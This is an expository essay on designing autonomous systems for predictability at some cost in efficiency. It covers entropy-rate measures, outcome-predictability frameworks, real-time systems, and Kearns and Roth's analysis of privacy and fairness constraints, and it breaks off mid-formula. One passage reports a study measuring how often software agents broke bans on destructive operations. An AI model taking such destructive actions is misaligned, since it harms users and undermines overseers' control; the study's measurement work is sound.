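# Predictability as a design goal for autonomous systems, and what it costs in efficiency

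## The choice between a predictable machine and an efficient one

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for some period without a person approving each one. Self-driving cars, warehouse robots and software agents that edit code are examples. Engineers can design such a machine so that people can foresee what it will do, but that design is sometimes slower, more expensive or less accurate than another they could have built. Treating predictability as a design goal means choosing the predictable design and accepting some loss of efficiency.

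A hypothetical delivery robot illustrates the choice. It carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward, and three corridors connect the two. One version always takes the middle corridor. The other checks the traffic before each trip and takes the fastest corridor. If its traffic information is right, the second version is never slower than the first, because it can always choose the middle corridor too, and it is faster on many trips. With the first version, though, a nurse pushing a bed knows where she will meet the robot, and a technician knows where to look if it breaks down. When is the slower, more predictable robot the better design?

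Whether a delivery robot should always use the same corridor or take the fastest route depends a good deal on conditions in the building. At night, when the corridors are empty, hardly anyone benefits from knowing the route in advance, so the faster route is better. At midday, the corridors are full of people who have to get out of the robot's way, and a predictable route helps them do so. But if a burst pipe closes the corridor, a robot that only uses that one can't make any deliveries.

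### Objectives, policies and constraints

The robot's objective is the quantity its designers want it to maximize or minimize, which here is delivery time. Efficiency means how much of the stated objective a system achieves for the resources it uses. Delivery time includes the seconds the robot loses but not the seconds a nurse loses waiting to see which way it will turn. A hospital that counted both might find the one-corridor robot more efficient overall, so part of the apparent loss of efficiency from predictability can come from an objective that leaves people out. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) offers some evidence that this happens in practice. People worked alongside a physical robot, and the results suggest that movements they could easily foresee or interpret improved task performance, comfort and trust.

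A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Take the middle corridor regardless of traffic" is a policy, and so is "measure the traffic and take the fastest corridor". A policy may also involve chance, as in "when all three corridors are clear, pick one at random".

An optimiser is a procedure that searches among possible policies for the one that scores best on the objective. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the usual objective is the expected value of

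R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For the delivery robot, each second on the road might carry a small negative reward and each arrival a large positive one. The sum contains everything the optimiser takes into account.

A constraint is a condition that the system must satisfy whatever else it optimises. "Use only the middle corridor" is a very strict one. Constraints only remove policies from the search, so the best available score either stays the same or falls, by an amount that depends on the constraint. The hospital could let the robot use any corridor provided that a screen on the ward shows the choice two minutes before departure, or let it change its usual corridor only at the start of a shift. Either rule would keep some of the time saved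 and give the staff some of the foresight, and designers can often find compromises like these between the two extremes.

### Why an optimiser is not foreseeable by default

Suppose two delivery policies are equally fast, but one takes the same route every day and the other alternates between routes at random. The delivery-time objective gives them the same score, so the optimiser may return either. If the random policy is one second faster, the optimiser returns it.

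Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues observe in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023) that agents trained by reinforcement learning have "no incentive" to follow predictable paths, because training maximises expected reward however unpredictable the paths are. Many training methods also reward the agent for varying its actions. This helps the agent discover when a new route is quicker, but it also makes its movements harder to forecast. In *Ethical Algorithm Design* (2020), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue more generally that we can't expect a trained model to have a property that nobody explicitly asked for.

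A robot optimised for efficiency may behave predictably by luck, but its designer can't count on this. If a hospital's middle corridor is the fastest route at every hour, the robot will take it every time, and the staff will find it regular. That regularity lasts only until traffic shifts, for example when the hospital opens a new wing.

A machine can surprise people without any randomness. The robot that takes the fastest corridor may always make the same choice given the same traffic readings. A dispatcher who sees those readings can predict every turn, but the robot looks capricious to a visitor in the corridor who doesn't see them. Predictability therefore depends on who is watching and what they know, and any definition of it has to account for that.

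A designer who wants predictable behaviour has to specify it, commonly either in the objective or as a constraint. Jarne Ornia and colleagues put it in the objective by subtracting a measure of unpredictability from the reward, multiplied by a weight that the designer sets. With this method, a large enough saving of time will still produce a surprising route, whereas a constraint rules that route out however much time it would save. They also say that predictability is not a necessary feature of all agents, or always a desirable one.

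### Where the debate comes from

Engineers faced this choice early in real-time systems, such as engine controllers and air traffic control systems, where a right answer that arrives too late counts as a failure. In *What is predictability for real-time systems?*, Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990) asked for a 100% guarantee that critical tasks would meet their timing requirements over the whole life of the system. They noted that, to give this guarantee, designers reserve computing resources for critical tasks even if those resources stand idle most of the time. They also thought that too many designers treated every task with a hard deadline as critical when only some were, and so produced overdesigned and inflexible systems.

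*Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) uses a small example to show that "real-time" means meeting deadlines, not simply being fast, as people outside the field tended to assume. A database starts job A, which locks some data so that no other job can use it. Job B then arrives, needs the same data, and has an earlier deadline. A conventional database serves jobs in order of arrival, so A finishes in time and B misses its deadline. A database designed around deadlines aborts A, runs B, then restarts A, and both finish in time. This second database is less efficient when measured by work per second, because it repeats part of A, but it meets both deadlines. *Real-time systems* (Fonseca, Lo Bello and Elmenreich, 2011), published in a reference work for engineers, names predictability, rather than high speed, as the most important property of a real-time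 system.

Engineers can calculate a deadline, but a person working with a machine in a cockpit or on a factory floor has to mentally predict what it will do. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) noted that the most advanced flight-deck automation sometimes left commercial pilots wondering what it was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also observed that the more a system adjusts to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in turn, because the system's adjustments cause confusion.

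In the 2010s roboticists studied the problem in the movement of a robot arm. When a person already knows what the robot is reaching for, predictable motion is the motion that person expects. When the person does not know, the robot can instead move in a way that reveals its goal early, which roboticists call legible motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, defined the two mathematically and found in experiments that they can conflict, although many had assumed that one followed from the other. Telling a designer to make a robot easy to foresee is therefore an incomplete instruction, because it does not specify which kind of motion is wanted.

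Kearns and Roth's *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), a book for general readers, dealt mainly with privacy and fairness. It argued for writing such values into algorithms as exact constraints and working out how much accuracy is lost as a result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed that predictability should take priority over performance. It used "predictability" mainly to mean the ability to anticipate whether a system's results will be good.

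*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether this problem shrinks by itself as machines improve. It examined 15 AI models working as agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software. On two standard sets of tasks, the researchers measured, among other things, whether an agent gave the same result when run again, coped with small changes in its instructions, and succeeded as often as its stated confidence implied. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose but reliability improved only a little. The overall reliability score is a plain average of scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, so a different weighting could change the size of the gap, but it would take an unusual one to show that reliability improves automatically with capability. The paper also argues that a system that fails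 in expected ways is better than one that fails rarely but unpredictably, a safety principle drawn from aviation and nuclear engineering that the experiments do not test.

### The arguments on each side

Four arguments favour the predictable design.

- **Trust:** people hand tasks readily to simple mechanisms whose workings they can see, and Klein and colleagues report that they are usually reluctant to trust complex agents to the same degree.
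- **Coordination:** someone who shares a task or a corridor with a machine can plan their own next step only if they can forecast the machine's.
- **Verification:** an engineer can show in advance that a machine meets a requirement only if the engineer can set limits on what the machine will do.
- **Accountability:** liability for damage depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and chosen differently, as *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* points out, so unpredictable machines make it harder to hold anyone responsible.

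Trust and coordination matter most where people work close to the machine. Verification and accountability matter just as much for a machine that nobody watches, so a designer may have good reason to want predictability even in a controller sealed inside an engine.

Three arguments count against it.

- **Lost performance:** every delivery that takes the middle corridor when another was clear arrives later than it had to, and in a hospital a late delivery can harm a patient.
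- **Exploitation:** a thief who wants the medicines can forecast the one-corridor robot just as well as the nurse can.
- **Unforeseen situations:** a machine whose behaviour follows a fixed plan copes badly with events outside the plan, and Stankovic and Ramamritham themselves warned that a team of robots on Mars, designed as if its surroundings held no surprises, would be too inflexible to react to unexpected events.

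## What it means for a machine to be predictable

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) describes predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" This covers both correct and incorrect results, and it depends on whether people can foresee them when the system goes into use, not on whether they follow logically from how the system works.

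Whether a machine is predictable depends on what is being predicted and how far ahead, as well as on who is predicting and what they know. A dispatcher with traffic readings can forecast which corridor a hospital robot will take on its next trip, but not which one it will take next Tuesday. Even a visitor without the readings can be fairly sure that the medicines will reach the ward.

Whether a machine is predictable depends on what is being predicted, who is predicting it, what information they have, and how far ahead they are predicting. Anyone who calls a machine predictable should specify all four. Otherwise, two people who agree on every fact about a robot can still disagree about whether it is predictable.

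*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, by Lexin Zhou and colleagues, considers three possible predictors: people, the system itself, and a separate program trained on records of where the system succeeded and failed. Many AI models can predict their own performance by attaching a probability of success to their answers. People are not always good at predicting. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 test in which people did only slightly better than random guessing when they forecast whether the language model GPT-4 would answer correctly.

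### Actions, outcomes and constraints

Behavioural predictability is how well a given observer can foresee a machine's actions, such as which corridor a hospital robot will take. Outcome predictability is how well the observer can foresee whether the result will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. Sometimes an observer only wants assurance that the machine will satisfy one constraint, such as never entering the operating theatre.

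People can often predict the result of a strong chess program's play without being able to predict its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) notes that the developers of the chess program Deep Blue did not know which move it would make at each turn. They could predict only that it would try to win, and it did win. A casual player facing such a program can't foresee its moves but can be nearly certain of losing. The player can also be sure that every move will be legal if the software generates only legal moves, which a programmer can check without knowing chess strategy.

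Yampolskiy also offers a general proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a machine smarter than any person. If someone could, he argues, that person could make the same decisions as the machine and would be just as smart, which is a contradiction. He accepts that people can still make forecasts better than chance, and that they may foresee the outcome without knowing the steps. The proof assumes that the machine has many actions to choose from. If a hospital's robot can only use the middle corridor, the staff can predict its route however intelligent it is.

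The opposite case is a machine whose actions are easy to foresee but whose errors are not. Zhou and colleagues imagine a program that is meant to sort complaints into five departments but sends every complaint to department 4. Anyone can foresee what it will do, and if 15% of complaints belong in department 4, it is right 15% of the time. But to predict which complaints it will get right, an observer has to recognise the ones that belong there, which is part of the program's job. The example suggests that keeping a system simple, as designers sometimes do in the hope of making it predictable, helps people foresee its actions more than the outcomes.

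Zhou and colleagues define predictability in this example as how often a predictor can correctly predict whether the program is right. They give 0.70 for the program that always chooses department 4 and 0.20 for one that chooses a department at random. Both figures look too low by that definition, because a predictor that always predicts "wrong" would be correct for 85% of complaints with the first program and 80% with the second. Such a predictor scores well only because the programs fail so often, and it wouldn't help the people who handle the complaints because it never identifies one that went to the right department.

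A machine that always fails is useless, but its outcomes are perfectly predictable. If the program always chose one of the four wrong departments, an observer could be certain that every complaint would be misrouted without knowing which department it would go to. A measure of outcome predictability is therefore safe to use only alongside a measure of how good the outcomes are.

An assurance about a constraint differs from a forecast because it concerns the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues measured how often software agents broke rules such as a ban on destructive operations, and how much harm followed. They left this safety score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. Instead, they treat any worsening in safety as the breach of a hard constraint. Engineers can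 often give such an assurance without being able to predict much else about a system's behaviour. For example, a hospital can keep a robot out of the operating theatre by locking the door.

### Determinism, reliability and explainability

A system is deterministic if the same input and starting state always give the same output. This might seem to guarantee predictability, but Musiolik, in *Predictability of AI Decisions*, notes that even very simple mathematical structures can produce unpredictable systems. A standard example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with

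4x(1 − x).

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, and so on. The rule involves no randomness, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step, on average. An observer whose starting value is off by one millionth can therefore predict the fifth number well, but cannot predict the sequence beyond about twenty steps. Machines that rely on sensors always start with some measurement error, although in most of them it grows more slowly or not at all.

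Yampolskiy points to a further obstacle, Rice's theorem, under which no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. An engineer can still write one particular program that other people can check, as engineers who design for predictability try to do.

Predictability also differs from reliability, the extent to which a system avoids failure, because a failure can be predictable. Doyle, Tucci and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues*, which collects definitions of terms that a panel of experts raised when asked about trust in autonomous systems. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a car that always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, and another that does better overall but fails at random. A driver can take over from the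 first car at dusk but never knows when to take over from the second, which Pacchiardi and colleagues judge less safe despite its better record.

The literature does not use these words consistently. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) follows them and asks, "When the system is confident, is it correct?" The predictor here is the machine itself. Both works keep this apart from consistency across repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, Rabanser and colleagues score its consistency on that task as

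(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does an agent that always fails.

Explainability means giving the reasons for a machine's decision, often after something has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues say that when a delivery robot fails to deliver a parcel, whether someone could have anticipated the failure matters more than whether someone can explain it afterwards. A passenger in a self-driving car may be able to tell from the weather and the road whether the car will cope, even if they understand nothing about its software. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also treats predictability and understandability as separate requirements: a system should do what people expect, and do it for reasons they can understand.

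### Measuring how well people can foresee outcomes

Zhou and colleagues use the word validity for how good a result is by whatever standard matters, such as correctness or safety. For a self-driving car, a journey might have validity 1 if the passengers arrive safely and 0 if they don't. Expected validity is the average over all the journeys that the car is likely to make. Most AI research has tried to raise this average, and the framework adds a second quantity, unpredictability:

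Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ]

Here F is a family of predictors. Each predictor p̂ takes facts about the task i, the system s and the user u, and returns a probability for the validity V. The function S compares this forecast with the actual outcome v and gives a penalty, or loss. E is the average over the tasks the system will face. Q is the average loss of the best predictor in the family, and a lower value means the outcomes are easier to predict.

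The family of predictors is deliberately limited in how much computing power, data or detail its members may use. Without a limit, the best predictor could foresee any deterministic system perfectly, and Q would be zero for many machines that baffle everyone who uses them. An engineer can choose the family to match the people or programs that will make the forecasts.

One common choice for S is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who forecasts heads with probability 0.7 on every toss loses (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when it lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails. The expected score is

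0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

Any other fixed forecast does worse. A forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25, and so does an overconfident forecast of 0.9. People therefore get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Even the best forecast has an expected score of 0.21 because the coin is random, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of information or skill, and a better predictor can reduce it.

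Zhou and colleagues apply the framework to six imaginary self-driving cars, A to F. All six have an expected validity of 62.5%, but they fail in different conditions. Car A's success depends on how winding the road is, so a simple curve relating windingness to the chance of success forecasts its journeys well. Car B is similar, except that its success depends on fog. For cars C and D, a predictor needs to know about both the road and the fog. Cars E and F seem to need a much more complicated predictor, if their failures follow a pattern at all. A passenger who can see the fog but doesn't know the route will find car B easy to forecast and car A hard, although the two are equally good on average.

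A single extra fact can make a machine much more predictable. Suppose that half of a car's journeys are on gentle roads, where it always arrives, and half are on winding roads, where it arrives one time in four. On average, it arrives 62.5% of the time. A predictor that uses only this average forecasts 0.625 for every journey, and its expected Brier score is about 0.234. A predictor that uses the road type as well forecasts 1 for gentle roads and 0.25 for winding ones. Its expected score is 0 on gentle roads and 0.1875 on winding roads, or about 0.094 overall. Taking account of the road type therefore reduces the car's unpredictability by more than half without any change to the car.

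Predictability matters most when the owner can decide not to use the car. The framework defines a system's validity envelope as the largest set of conditions in which its expected validity stays above one chosen threshold and the error in predicting it stays below another. If the owner in the example wants the car to arrive every time, the envelope is the gentle roads. She can let the car drive itself on those and take the wheel on winding roads. The car then drives itself on half as many journeys and never fails. An owner who couldn't tell the roads apart would have to accept failure on 37.5% of journeys or leave the car at home.

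Zhou and colleagues report a 2022 experiment in which several versions of the language model GPT-3 did an ordinary office task, converting data into a consistent format. Before the model ran, a small separate program estimated each request's chance of success and rejected those below 1%. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% of all requests to 69.2% of those that remained. The models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts than the separate program, but obtaining it required running the model on every request.

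Pacchiardi and colleagues tried the idea on 41 language models and a large set of exam questions, with less encouraging results. They trained simple predictors that used only the text of each question. Most did about as well as guessing, and only a few were noticeably better. When the error rate on accepted questions had to be 20% or less, the best pairs of model and predictor could accept a good share of the questions. When it had to be 10% or less, that share dropped drastically. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the predictors were deliberately basic, so the results reflect the predictors as much as the models. A better predictor may find patterns in errors that seemed random in this experiment.

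### The case for putting predictability before performance

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for this priority by first pointing out that nobody can fully verify a general-purpose AI system, because it has no complete specification to check against and its users may ask it to do almost anything. An average success rate is not much help either. Knowing that 62.5% of journeys go well doesn't tell a passenger about to drive into the mountains in fog whether this one will. Zhou and colleagues think developers can realistically offer a system that is "predictably valid" instead, meaning that people can tell in advance where it will work.

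They argue that other goals depend on predictability. A human driver who is supposed to take over in difficult conditions must recognise them early enough, and if she can't, they say, having her at the wheel may make things worse. A rule that keeps the car at home when the risk is too high requires an estimate of the risk. Doing what the user wants also involves prediction. If a passenger asks for the shortest way home after a heavy dinner, and winding roads have made him sick before, the car can serve him well only if part of the system anticipates how he will feel.

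The six cars are all equally good on average, so they show only that predictability is preferable when everything else is equal. To justify putting predictability ahead of performance, someone has to show that a worse system can be the better choice because its failures are easier to foresee.

Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate this with two systems. One answers 66% of questions correctly, and forecasts of its success have a Brier score of 0.132. The other answers only 50% correctly but is more predictable, with a Brier score of 0.029. Users who will tolerate few errors can safely give more questions to the 50% system, because they can tell which ones it will get right. If a person can answer the questions they hold back, the 50% system does nearly half of the work with very few mistakes. If every question has to go to the machine, the 66% system gives more right answers, and knowing about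 failures in advance doesn't prevent them. The argument for prioritizing predictability is therefore strong where users can decline to use the machine and have something else to fall back on, and weak otherwise.

Zhou and colleagues don't suggest maximising predictability alone, since a system that always fails would score best. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoid rewarding such a system by scoring each model on its accuracy on the questions that its predictor accepts. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends looking for a Pareto frontier, the set of designs that can't be improved on one goal without giving up some of another. In a competition where AI agents performed navigation tasks, the entrant Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. The paper says that plotting accuracy against predictability could make Juohmaru preferable, but if no other entrant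 beat either of them on both counts, both are on the frontier, and the choice depends on how much accuracy a user would give up for better forecasts.

They also accept that people often don't want to foresee everything. Someone who asks an AI system to write a wedding invitation hopes for something she wouldn't have thought of, and wants to know in advance only that it will be good. Passengers in a self-driving car need to know that they will arrive safely, not when the car will brake or change lanes. The argument for priority is about outcomes, so it gives little support to having the delivery robot always take the middle corridor. The fixed route helps the nurse with the bed, who needs to foresee where the robot will go even if it never fails to deliver.

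### Measuring how uncertain the actions are

For actions, Jarne Ornia and colleagues measure unpredictability by the entropy rate. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty about a random choice. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A choice with a certain result has an entropy of 0 bits, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy rate is the average uncertainty per step over a long run of behaviour:

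h = limit, as T grows, of H(X₁, X₂, …, X_T) / T

where X₁ is the machine's state at the first step, X₂ its state at the next, and so on. If the next state depends only on the present one, the calculation is simple: find the entropy of the next step from each state, then average these values according to how often the machine is in each state.

Suppose that a delivery robot has just two corridors, middle and side, and consider three ways of choosing between them.

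| How the robot chooses | Trips through the middle corridor | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Switches corridor on every trip | 50% | 0 bits per trip |
| Repeats its last corridor 90% of the time | 50% | 0.469 bits per trip |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 1 bit per trip |

The middle value is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), whichever corridor the robot used last. All three robots use each corridor equally often, so an observer could not tell them apart from the totals. Someone who saw the last trip can predict the next one perfectly for the switching robot and with 90% accuracy for the robot that usually repeats itself, but can only guess for the robot that tosses a coin.

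The entropy rate measures uncertainty for an observer who has watched the robot and learned its habits. A visitor who arrives at the hospital without having seen the last trip has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next trip for each of the three robots. Lowering the entropy rate therefore helps the nurses on the ward more than the visitors, unless the hospital also posts a description of the robot's habits.

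Entropy also does not measure the consequences of actions. An unexpected turn into an empty corridor adds as much entropy as an equally unlikely turn into the path of a wheelchair, and a robot that takes the same route to the wrong ward every day has an entropy rate of zero.

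## Kearns and Roth on what a constraint costs

A measure such as the entropy rate lets an engineer state predictability as an exact condition that a machine must meet. The engineer then needs to know how much efficiency the machine will lose by meeting it. In *The Ethical Algorithm*, Kearns and Roth studied this question for privacy and fairness in algorithms that learn from data, and much of their reasoning doesn't depend on which property the constraint protects.

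### Corner solutions

Kearns and Roth write in their 2020 summary of the book that most documented cases of algorithmic bias do not seem to result from bad intentions. Engineers applied the usual machine learning tools and got consequences they hadn't anticipated. Ethical engineers are therefore necessary but far from sufficient, and the algorithms have to change too.

Part of the trouble comes from what Kearns and Roth call "corner solutions", which are best answers at the extreme edge of the permitted range. Suppose a hospital robot's trips take 180 seconds by the middle corridor and 179 seconds by a side corridor. Each trip moved to the side corridor lowers the average time, so the best policy sends every trip that way to save one second. If a new door then adds two seconds to the side corridor, the best policy sends every trip by the middle corridor instead. A large model has thousands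 or millions of adjustable numbers, and small differences in the data can have large effects on many of them. Kearns and Roth think people can be confident of little about such a model except that it scores well on its stated objective.

Minimising average error can also produce unequal results. In Carnegie Council's podcast *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019), Kearns discusses a face-recognition system trained on photographs of which 75% show white people. As an illustration with invented error rates, suppose one model misidentifies 5% of white people and 20% of black people, for an average error of 8.75%, while another misidentifies 10% of each group. An optimiser that minimises average error selects the first model, even though nobody told it to treat the groups unequally.

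Removing race from the data doesn't solve this. Kearns says that in the United States a ZIP code is already closely correlated with race, and a model can combine several harmless-looking facts into a substitute for it. Hiding race can even make the errors more unequal, because the algorithm then has to fit a single model to groups that differ. Kearns and Roth conclude that designers should precisely define the property they want, then constrain the algorithm's outputs instead of its inputs.

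### What privacy costs in accuracy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is their main example of a vague value that researchers turned into an exact constraint. Informally, it guarantees plausible deniability: nobody who sees a published statistic should be able to tell much better than chance whether a particular person's data went into it. Formally, a publishing procedure M satisfies the constraint if

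Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee. When ε is 0, one person's record can't affect the published result at all, and neither can anyone else's, so the result is useless. Larger values permit more influence and give less privacy.

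Suppose that a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain diagnosis, and the true count is 120. It can satisfy the constraint by adding a random number from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. With scale 1/ε, the probability density of publishing the value y when the true count is n is

(ε/2) × e^(−ε|y − n|).

Adding or removing one patient changes n by at most 1, so the density at any y changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the error is √2/ε, so the hospital can calculate the loss of accuracy before it publishes anything.

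| ε | Standard deviation of the error | 95% of published counts fall within | Highest certainty for someone who starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 patients | 3 patients of the truth | 73% |
| 0.1 | 14 patients | 30 patients of the truth | 52.5% |

The last column applies to someone who knows every other patient's record but has no idea whether one particular patient is in the data. At ε = 0.1, the published count lets them guess at most slightly better than a coin toss, but the error in the hospital's count is ten times as large as at ε = 1.

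An error of 14 is more than a tenth of a count of 120 patients but a negligible fraction of a million, so the same constraint can badly distort a small clinic's count and barely affect a national health service's. Kearns gives an example from Apple, whose phones add a random number to a user's weekly hours in each app before reporting them. Seven hours in a game might be reported as twelve, or as minus one. If the noise on each phone had a standard deviation of five hours, the average over 100 million phones would be off by only about two seconds.

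Kearns and Roth call the choice of how much accuracy to give up for privacy a policy decision with no universal answer, but they say the definition gives people a language for arguing about it.

Adding constraints to a system doesn't necessarily make its behaviour more predictable. Differential privacy gives everyone certainty about one property of the procedure, but it makes the individual output harder to predict. A clerk who knows that the true count is 120 can predict what the hospital will publish only if the hospital adds no noise.

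### The frontier between accuracy and fairness

*The Ethical Algorithm* illustrates how fairness can reduce accuracy with an imaginary college that admits students by test score alone. CSE 163's *Tradeoff Between Accuracy and Fairness*, a university course page, retells the example with 16 Circle applicants, 9 of whom would succeed at the college, and 8 Square applicants, 5 of whom would. Circles tend to have higher scores, for reasons that may have little to do with how well they would do in college.

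The college admits everyone above a threshold. A decision is correct if it admits someone who would succeed or rejects someone who wouldn't. One measure of unfairness is the gap between the two groups in the share of capable applicants whom the college rejects. The course page gives the figures for two thresholds. The figures for admitting or rejecting everyone can be calculated from the number of capable applicants.

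| Admission rule | Correct decisions | Capable Circles rejected | Capable Squares rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 17 of 24 | 1 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 89 points |
| Lower threshold | 16 of 24 | 1 of 9 | 3 of 5 | 49 points |
| Admit everyone | 14 of 24 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 5 | 0 points |
| Reject everyone | 10 of 24 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 | 0 points |

The college makes the fewest mistakes with the high threshold, but it rejects every capable Square. If it uses the lower threshold, it admits two of them along with three Circles who would fail, which adds one mistake overall.

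To find the Pareto frontier, the college calculates the error and the gap for every possible threshold. It then discards any rule that does worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. It discards the rule of rejecting everyone, because admitting everyone has the same gap and gets four more decisions right. None of the other three rules in the table beats another on both measures, so the calculation can't determine which of them is best.

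The rule a college picks implies how much accuracy it will give up for fairness. Moving from the high threshold to the lower one loses one correct decision and narrows the gap by 40 points. Moving on to admitting everyone loses two more and narrows the gap by another 49 points, or about 24 per decision. If these are the options, a college that chooses the lower threshold is acting as though a correct decision were worth between 24 and 40 points of gap. In a passage of their book that CSE 163 quotes, Kearns and Roth say there is "simply no escaping the Pareto frontier". A college that refuses to look at the frontier will still either accept some such tradeoff or choose a rule that it could make more accurate or fairer without making it worse on the other measure.

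Mathematics can't determine how much to give up for a constraint, because the right amount depends on what is at stake. Kearns and Roth think racial bias does far more harm in lending than in online advertisements, so a lender might insist on nearly equal rates of false rejection even if it loses profit. In an interview with Akst, a contributor to the *Pennsylvania Gazette*, Kearns says that political leaders, philosophers and other stakeholders should make these judgements and state them precisely enough for programmers to implement.

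People also have to choose a measure of fairness before they can draw a frontier, and researchers have proved that several plausible measures are incompatible. Kearns complains in the podcast that only a few specialists make this choice, and he would like surveys on whether the rest of society agrees with them.

### Whether a constraint can be free

In the podcast, Kearns says that imposing a definition of fairness will certainly reduce predictive accuracy. He is more careful with Akst, saying that if the most accurate model discriminates, then it is a tautology that removing the discrimination gives a less accurate model. The careful version is correct, because the loss from a constraint is the best score available without it minus the best score available with it. The loss is zero whenever at least one of the best designs already meets the constraint. A rule that keeps a hospital robot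 in the middle corridor doesn't reduce efficiency while that corridor is fastest, and it still makes the robot more predictable for staff, because the robot won't change its route if another corridor becomes faster.

How much accuracy a constraint sacrifices also depends on what else the designer has ruled out. In the admissions example, suppose the college kept the high threshold for Circles and used the lower one for Squares. It would admit the two extra Squares without the three Circles who fail, and get 19 of 24 decisions right. The gap would be 49 points, the same as with the lower threshold for everyone. This rule is fairer and more accurate than the high threshold, so the apparent loss of accuracy from fairness came from using one threshold for everyone. The college may have no choice about that, since the law often forbids using race in such decisions, as CSE 163 points out. But an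 engineer who finds that a constraint greatly reduces performance should check whether some other constraint is responsible.

The measured loss from a constraint can be wrong when the objective or the data is wrong. Kearns describes a police force that arrests minorities more often than other people for the same conduct, and a model that forecasts crime from arrests. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but one produces two thirds of the arrests. Requiring the model to predict equal crime in both will appear to reduce its accuracy, because each district's predicted share will be about 17 percentage points away from its share of arrests. Yet the constrained forecast matches actual crime exactly. Kearns and Roth mention a similar problem in medicine, where algorithms have used the cost of a patient's care to measure how ill the patient is, although less is spent on people with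 little access to care, however ill they are. A hospital makes the same kind of mistake if it times its robot but not the nurses who wait for it.

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, show that the frontier's shape depends on the information the algorithm receives. For two groups of patients, Red and Blue, they call an algorithm more accurate if it makes fewer errors for both groups and fairer if the two error rates are closer. They call the inputs group-balanced if the best algorithm for each group makes fewer errors on that group than on the other. With balanced inputs, the only trade-off is between accuracy for Red patients and accuracy for Blue patients. No amount of weight on fairness could then justify a proposal that made diagnosis worse for both groups.

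Inputs are group-skewed if one group has the lower error rate even under the algorithm that is best for the other. This can happen when a hospital keeps more accurate records for rich patients than for poor ones. Suppose the best algorithm for Blue patients gets 25% of them wrong, but only 12% of Red patients. No algorithm can bring the Blue rate below 25%, so anyone who wants a gap smaller than 13 points has to accept more errors for Red patients, and usually for Blue patients too. Some people would accept this. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects preferred a more equal division of payoffs to one that would have made somebody better off and nobody worse off. They also examined two healthcare datasets and found skewed inputs in one and a borderline case of balance in the other, so both kinds of frontier are relevant in practice.

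Better records for poor patients could therefore reduce the performance lost to fairness without any change in how much people value it. When an engineer measures how much a constraint reduces performance, the result applies to one set of sensors and data, and may change with new ones.

### Training that gives the same result twice

More recent work by Kearns, Roth and others comes closer to predictability. If a company trains a model twice on different samples from the same population, the two versions may disagree about many individual cases even when they are equally accurate overall. Engineers call the resulting changes "churn", and try to reduce it because it disrupts other systems that rely on the first version. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, ask when separately trained models will agree without any coordination. They measure disagreement, D,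 as the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, and use the identity

D = 2 × (E₁ + E₂ − 2E₀)

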